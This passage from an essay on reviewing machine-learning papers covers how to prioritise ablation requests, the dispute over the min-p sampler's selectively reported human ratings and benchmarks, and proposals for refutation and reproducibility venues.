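The models are better at suggesting that authors remove a component than at proposing a sensible replacement. When they propose changes, they often suggest testing more values of a hyperparameter, which rarely shows why a method works. They also tend to produce a fixed number of suggestions regardless of how many the paper needs. Some of their suggestions are for experiments already in the paper. For a paper on pretraining for self-driving cars, Llama 3.1 suggested ablations of the masking strategy and the rendering module, although the paper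 already reported experiments on both.

A needless request may take little compute for a DPO variant. AlphaPO needed 18 GPU-hours per run, and at that rate two extra ablations with four seeds each would take 144 GPU-hours. In reinforcement learning on a large model, the same two requests could use up the authors' remaining compute budget for the rebuttal period and leave nothing for the more important run. A long list of requests also makes it easy for authors to answer the harmless ones and skip the damaging one.

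False alarms are easier to identify in planted-error tests, because an arithmetic mistake is either there or not. In Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and mathematics was the main source of false positives. Those rates are low enough for a strong model to be useful for checking every number and claim against the tables, provided a person confirms each discrepancy before sending it to the authors.

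Requests for new experiments need more judgement. A reviewer can have a model list a method's components and possible ablations, then consider which sentence in the paper would have to change if each ablation came out badly. In the fictional paper, a high score without the filter would weaken the claim that filtering matters, and a low score would weaken the claim that the new loss deserves the credit. Trying a sixth value of $\beta$ for the new method would probably change no sentence, so the reviewer doesn't need to request it.

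## Requesting the missing evidence and correcting the record

When a reviewer decides that a missing experiment matters, the authors need to know what to run and why. A good request includes the claim in doubt, the missing comparison, the smallest experiment that would decide the question, and what each result would mean for the paper. There doesn't seem to be any study of which wording gets the most useful answers, so the advice below rests mostly on the arithmetic in earlier sections.

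### Two requests for the same experiment

Take the shortened version of the fictional paper, whose authors left the margin and filter rows out of the table. It reports 41.0 for the new method, 35.0 for DPO and 38.0 without the pair weights, and its abstract credits the new loss. One reviewer might write:

> The ablations are insufficient and the baselines are weak. Please add more of both, with more seeds. I suspect the filter accounts for the entire improvement.

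The authors could satisfy this reviewer by adding a KTO row and two more seeds for a comparison that nobody doubted. The last sentence is on the right track but doesn't ask for anything. Another reviewer with the same suspicion might write:

> The abstract attributes the six-point gain over DPO to the new loss. Your method trains on filtered pairs and DPO on unfiltered ones, so I can't separate the loss's effect from the filter's. Could you train DPO on the filtered pairs, using the settings you already chose for DPO, and report four seeds each for that baseline and your full method? If DPO reaches about 41, the filter explains the gain and the abstract should say so. If DPO stays near 35 even after a short search over learning rates, the loss explains the gain on filtered data and I will raise my score. A result in between would support crediting both. If you already have these runs, the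 existing scores are enough.

This reviewer asks for DPO with the filter rather than the new method without it, because DPO might benefit from the filter just as much. Four seeds per method should be roughly enough to detect a six-point difference.

Reusing DPO's old settings keeps the first step small. If DPO reaches 41 with them, it needs no further tuning, because better settings could only strengthen the conclusion. The authors have to tune DPO again only if the score is low. The last sentence of the comment lets them report an omitted run without explaining why they left it out.

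### Ranking requests and narrowing claims

Authors usually accept reasonable requests for ablations, but they have limited time and compute during a rebuttal. A reviewer can list the possible requests with a rough cost for each. These estimates for the fictional paper assume 18 GPU-hours per run, as for AlphaPO, and four seeds per row:

| Request | Extra training | What the answer could change |
|---|---|---|
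| Scores of all existing runs of the full method | None | Whether 41.0 is a typical run or the best of many |
| Number of prompts that only one of the two models won | None | How certain the gain is on these prompts |
| DPO on filtered pairs, with more seeds of the full method | About 144 GPU-hours | Whether the loss deserves the credit |
| Full method without the filter | About 72 GPU-hours | Whether the loss helps on ordinary data |
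| All five trained rows on a second model | About 360 GPU-hours | How widely the claims apply |

The first two requests need only saved files, so the reviewer can make them in every review. The third request takes twice as much compute as the fourth, but it comes first among the remaining requests because the abstract depends on it. The reviewer should tell the authors which request could change the recommendation and mark the rest as optional.

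Sometimes a reviewer should ask for a narrower claim instead of another experiment. Suppose the authors call the margin essential, and their only evidence is a drop of 0.4 points without it. By the earlier approximation, detecting a true difference that small would take about 500 runs of each version, or more than 18,000 GPU-hours, which no reviewer should request. The authors can instead write that the margin had no measurable effect in their runs. A narrower claim is also the better request when the paper's table contradicts the broad one, or when the authors can't run experiments on the second model and are willing to name the one they tested. If they refuse both the experiment and the narrower wording, the reviewer can call the claim unsupported without suggesting that anyone hid a result.

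### Following a result into the final version

A new result in a rebuttal does little for later readers if it never reaches the paper. The reviewer can ask the area chair to name the promised row in the written decision, and save a copy of the rebuttal. When the final version appears, the reviewer can check whether it includes the row, matches the number in the rebuttal, gives the settings and seeds, and changes the sentence that the result called into question. An unchanged sentence is the easiest problem to miss, since authors can add a damaging row to a table and leave the abstract as it was.

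Changes that no reviewer requested need checking too. After ICLR 2025 finished reviewing a paper on a method called min-p, its authors added a baseline to a table of human ratings. Schaeffer (2025), who had told them it was missing, describes the change in the blog post *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. The authors posted a public comment about some of their changes, but Schaeffer considers the comment incomplete and no substitute for a new review.

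### The min-p dispute

Min-p is a way of generating text from a finished model, not a post-training method, but the dispute over it involves almost every problem in this audit. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler picks one. Basic sampling picks according to those probabilities after adjusting them for temperature. Top-p sampling first discards unlikely tokens, keeping the likeliest ones until their probabilities add up to $p$. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a cutoff that depends on the model's confidence:

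$$p_{\text{scaled}} = p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token and $p_{\text{base}}$ is a number the user chooses. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below $p_{\text{scaled}}$. If the top five tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1% and $p_{\text{base}}$ is 0.1, the cutoff is 8% and min-p keeps only the first token. Top-p with $p = 0.9$ would keep three. When the model's prediction is less certain, the cutoff falls and min-p allows more variety.

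The version ICLR reviewed presented min-p as better than top-p in both quality and diversity, citing benchmarks, a language model judge and human ratings. It also stated that over 54,000 GitHub repositories, with 1.1 million stars between them, used min-p. The paper had the 18th-highest score of all submissions, and ICLR chose it for an oral presentation. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair praised the community's adoption of min-p.

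A PhD student then spent three months trying to improve on min-p and began to suspect that any sampler could win if a researcher chose which results to present. This led to a full re-examination by Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, which has the same title as the blog post.

#### The human ratings

In the human evaluation, 54 people rated sets of three stories for quality and diversity on a scale of 1 to 10. The paper described a comparison of min-p with top-p, but when Schaeffer and colleagues opened the published data, they found that participants had also rated basic sampling. The paper didn't mention those scores, which made up a third of the data. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that they had collected the scores. The published accounts don't explain the omission or show that they chose it after seeing the results, so the omission doesn't establish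 intent.

The paper also claimed that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p in all settings, based on one statistical test that pooled them. Half of these settings used top-p with $p = 0.1$, which keeps so few tokens that the stories come out nearly alike. The scores in the latest version of the paper show how much this mattered. Min-p leads top-p by an average of 4.6 points on diversity and 1.8 on quality when $p = 0.1$, but by 0.4 and 0.3 at the more usual $p = 0.9$.

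Schaeffer and colleagues tested the second group of settings separately, comparing min-p with both baselines on both ratings at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons at the 5% level, and in one after a Bonferroni correction. However, its average was higher in all 12, so "consistently" accurately describes the averages. Requiring all 12 differences to be significant is a very strict test, and failing it doesn't show that the samplers are equal.

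The restored baseline gives a better idea of the noise. Basic sampling has no $p$ to vary, so its two scores at each temperature are for the same method, yet they differ by up to 0.6 points and by 0.3 on average. Min-p's lead over a reasonable top-p is about that size. Readers of the original table, which omitted basic sampling, could not have made this check. Every participant rated the same three stories for each setting, so adding participants would not show whether three other stories would have scored the same.

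#### The benchmarks and the judge

To check the benchmark claims, Schaeffer and colleagues ran about 6,000 GPU-hours of tests on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They tested nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, with four samplers and 31 temperatures. To tune each sampler equally, they drew the same number of settings at random for each, kept the best score and repeated this 150 times. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the other samplers. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the test used a prompt format meant only for Llama models, which Schaeffer's team had copied from the Nguyen team's notebook. When Schaeffer's team repeated the test with the standard format, min-p did better on two Gemma models, but the overall result stayed the same.

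The two teams were partly answering different questions. These are GSM8K scores for Mistral 7B from Nguyen and colleagues:

| Temperature | Top-p (%) | Min-p (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the likeliest token) | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

At high temperatures, min-p is far better. But someone who only wants correct answers would choose a temperature near zero, where the samplers hardly differ. The critics' method lets each sampler use its best temperature. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at fixed temperatures because users often pick one. They also report that, for the same model, min-p gives a better trade-off between accuracy and diversity over 20 settings of each method. The critics' test can't refute this result because it measured only accuracy.

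The evidence from the language model judge was weaker. Min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. At temperature 1.0, the paper reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.0, not 50.1) and the lower of two for top-p (50.1, not 50.4). All four are within the margin of error of about 3.7 points. The latest version reports the higher figure for top-p. It also reports min-p's best win rate, 56.5 at temperature 1.5, against 53.2 for basic sampling. But an appendix table lists 52.9 for a second seed at what appear to be the same settings, which would have put min-p slightly behind basic sampling in the main table.

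#### The authors' response

Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the adoption figures, explaining that the numbers came from searching GitHub for terms like "min_p", which produced many false positives. The critics had added up the stars of eight leading language model projects and found only 453,000. A careless search explains the original figures without anyone having invented a number, though Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, calls them "fabricated". The min-p paper now cites the stars of projects that include min-p as an option, which indicates how widely available it is but not how many people use it.

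They also ran a second human evaluation with full-length stories, more common settings for top-p and different software. They thought the first study had understated min-p's advantage because its software applied temperature after discarding tokens and participants rated incoherent text highly. In the new study, min-p scored 5.8 for quality at temperature 3, compared with 1.2 for top-p. At temperature 1, where stories were better overall, the same min-p setting scored 7.6, basic sampling 7.4 and top-p 6.7.

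The latest version of the paper still gives min-p a diversity score of 7.80 at temperature 2, but the critics calculate 5.80 from the posted data. A score of 7.80 would be the highest for diversity in the study, and users might accept somewhat lower quality in exchange. If the score is 5.80, they could get more diversity and better quality by lowering the temperature.

The authors no longer claim that participants "frequently noted" min-p's coherence and creativity, and now describe the feedback as varied. But the same section still concludes that min-p is better in quality and diversity. The data support the narrower claim that min-p keeps text usable at temperatures where top-p fails.

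#### What happened to the critique

Schaeffer reports that the critics wrote to ICLR's program chairs, who told them to post a comment on the review site. Conferences rejected the critique at least twice. At ICML 2026, it went to an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct", and the ethics reviewer advised removing accusatory framing. Other reviewers disliked the focus on a single paper or suggested a reproducibility venue. This is one side's account, and the word "fabricated" shows why a reviewer might worry about tone, but tone doesn't affect whether a third of the ratings were missing.

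Meanwhile, a paper that won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025 found that different language models give very similar answers, and tested min-p as a possible remedy. With min-p, 81% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and the paper concluded that developers need to solve the problem in training. Schaeffer objects that if min-p doesn't increase diversity, the test is weak evidence about sampling in general.

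*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* eventually appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). It then received an Outstanding Paper Award in the 2026 reproducibility track at NeurIPS, about 17 months after its first release.

### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer, Kazdan and twelve others argue in a 2025 position paper that conferences should create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Journals can publish corrections and force retractions, but the large machine learning conferences leave both to the authors. Critics can post on social media or a review site, where few people see the criticism and no independent expert checks it.

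One of their examples comes from post-training. OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarizing Reddit posts, whose main trend Huang and colleagues later reproduced, gave the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for how far a model moves from its starting point if it generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Later work showed that the formula gives only an upper limit. If a model always gives the same answer, choosing among four copies changes nothing, so the true distance is zero, but the formula gives 0.64. Other researchers had used the formula to study what happens when models optimize a reward too hard. As far as the proposal's authors know, nobody has rechecked those results.

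Under the proposal, reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, addresses a central claim, helps future work and concerns an influential paper. The criticized authors could respond during review, and the conference would link the critique to the original. The proposal answers three objections:

- **Main tracks already publish important critiques.** One on reinforcement learning even won an award. The proposal replies that such papers have a harder time in review, though it admits to relying partly on anecdotes because there is little published evidence.
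- **A special track would attract petty or hostile submissions.** The review criteria and the right of reply are meant to prevent this, but only a trial could show whether they would.
- **Refutations can be wrong.** The authors of one critique of a defence against adversarial attacks later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Inviting the original authors into the review would help catch such errors.

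The criteria create another problem, which the proposal doesn't discuss. If reviewers reward critiques for overturning widely held beliefs, a careful replication that confirms a method has little chance of acceptance. The track would then publish mostly failures, and readers would overestimate how often published methods fail.

### The Reproducibility Challenge at NeurIPS

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge avoids that problem by welcoming confirmations and partial replications as well as failures. It began at ICLR in 2018 and held its first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025. It is now an official NeurIPS track, which the NeurIPS blog post *MLRC 2026* describes as another step in increasing the incentives for this work.

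NeurIPS's 2026 *Call for Reproducibility Papers* required that TMLR accept a paper between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. The Challenge's committee then checks only whether the paper suits the track. The papers stay in TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's, and authors present them only at the Sydney site, on 10 December this year.

Running one missing ablation probably wouldn't be enough. According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the journal could reject a report that re-runs a paper's experiments without finding anything of wider use. A study of whether data filtering explains the gains of several DPO variants would have a better chance. The call also limits the track to papers published since 2025, so on a strict reading a replication of the original DPO or SimPO paper wouldn't qualify.

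The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) accepted 16 papers. Two concern the same method for interpreting small networks, two re-examine a fairness method called FACTER, and the Best Paper Award went to the AuditOwl study of NeurIPS code. No title concerns RLHF or preference optimization. It is unclear from the list whether researchers submitted no such papers, TMLR rejected them, or the date limit ruled them out.

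The track already fulfills part of the refutations proposal. The min-p critique is largely a reanalysis of published data, so the track evidently accepts more than straightforward re-runs. But the call doesn't guarantee a link from the original paper to the critique, or a formal right of reply for the original authors.

Authors who discover a problem in their own method before publication can also submit to the NeurIPS category for negative results. That category has a high bar, and a report that one margin had no effect would probably not meet it. The fictional team might do better with a paper that explains why its filter helped and its new loss didn't.
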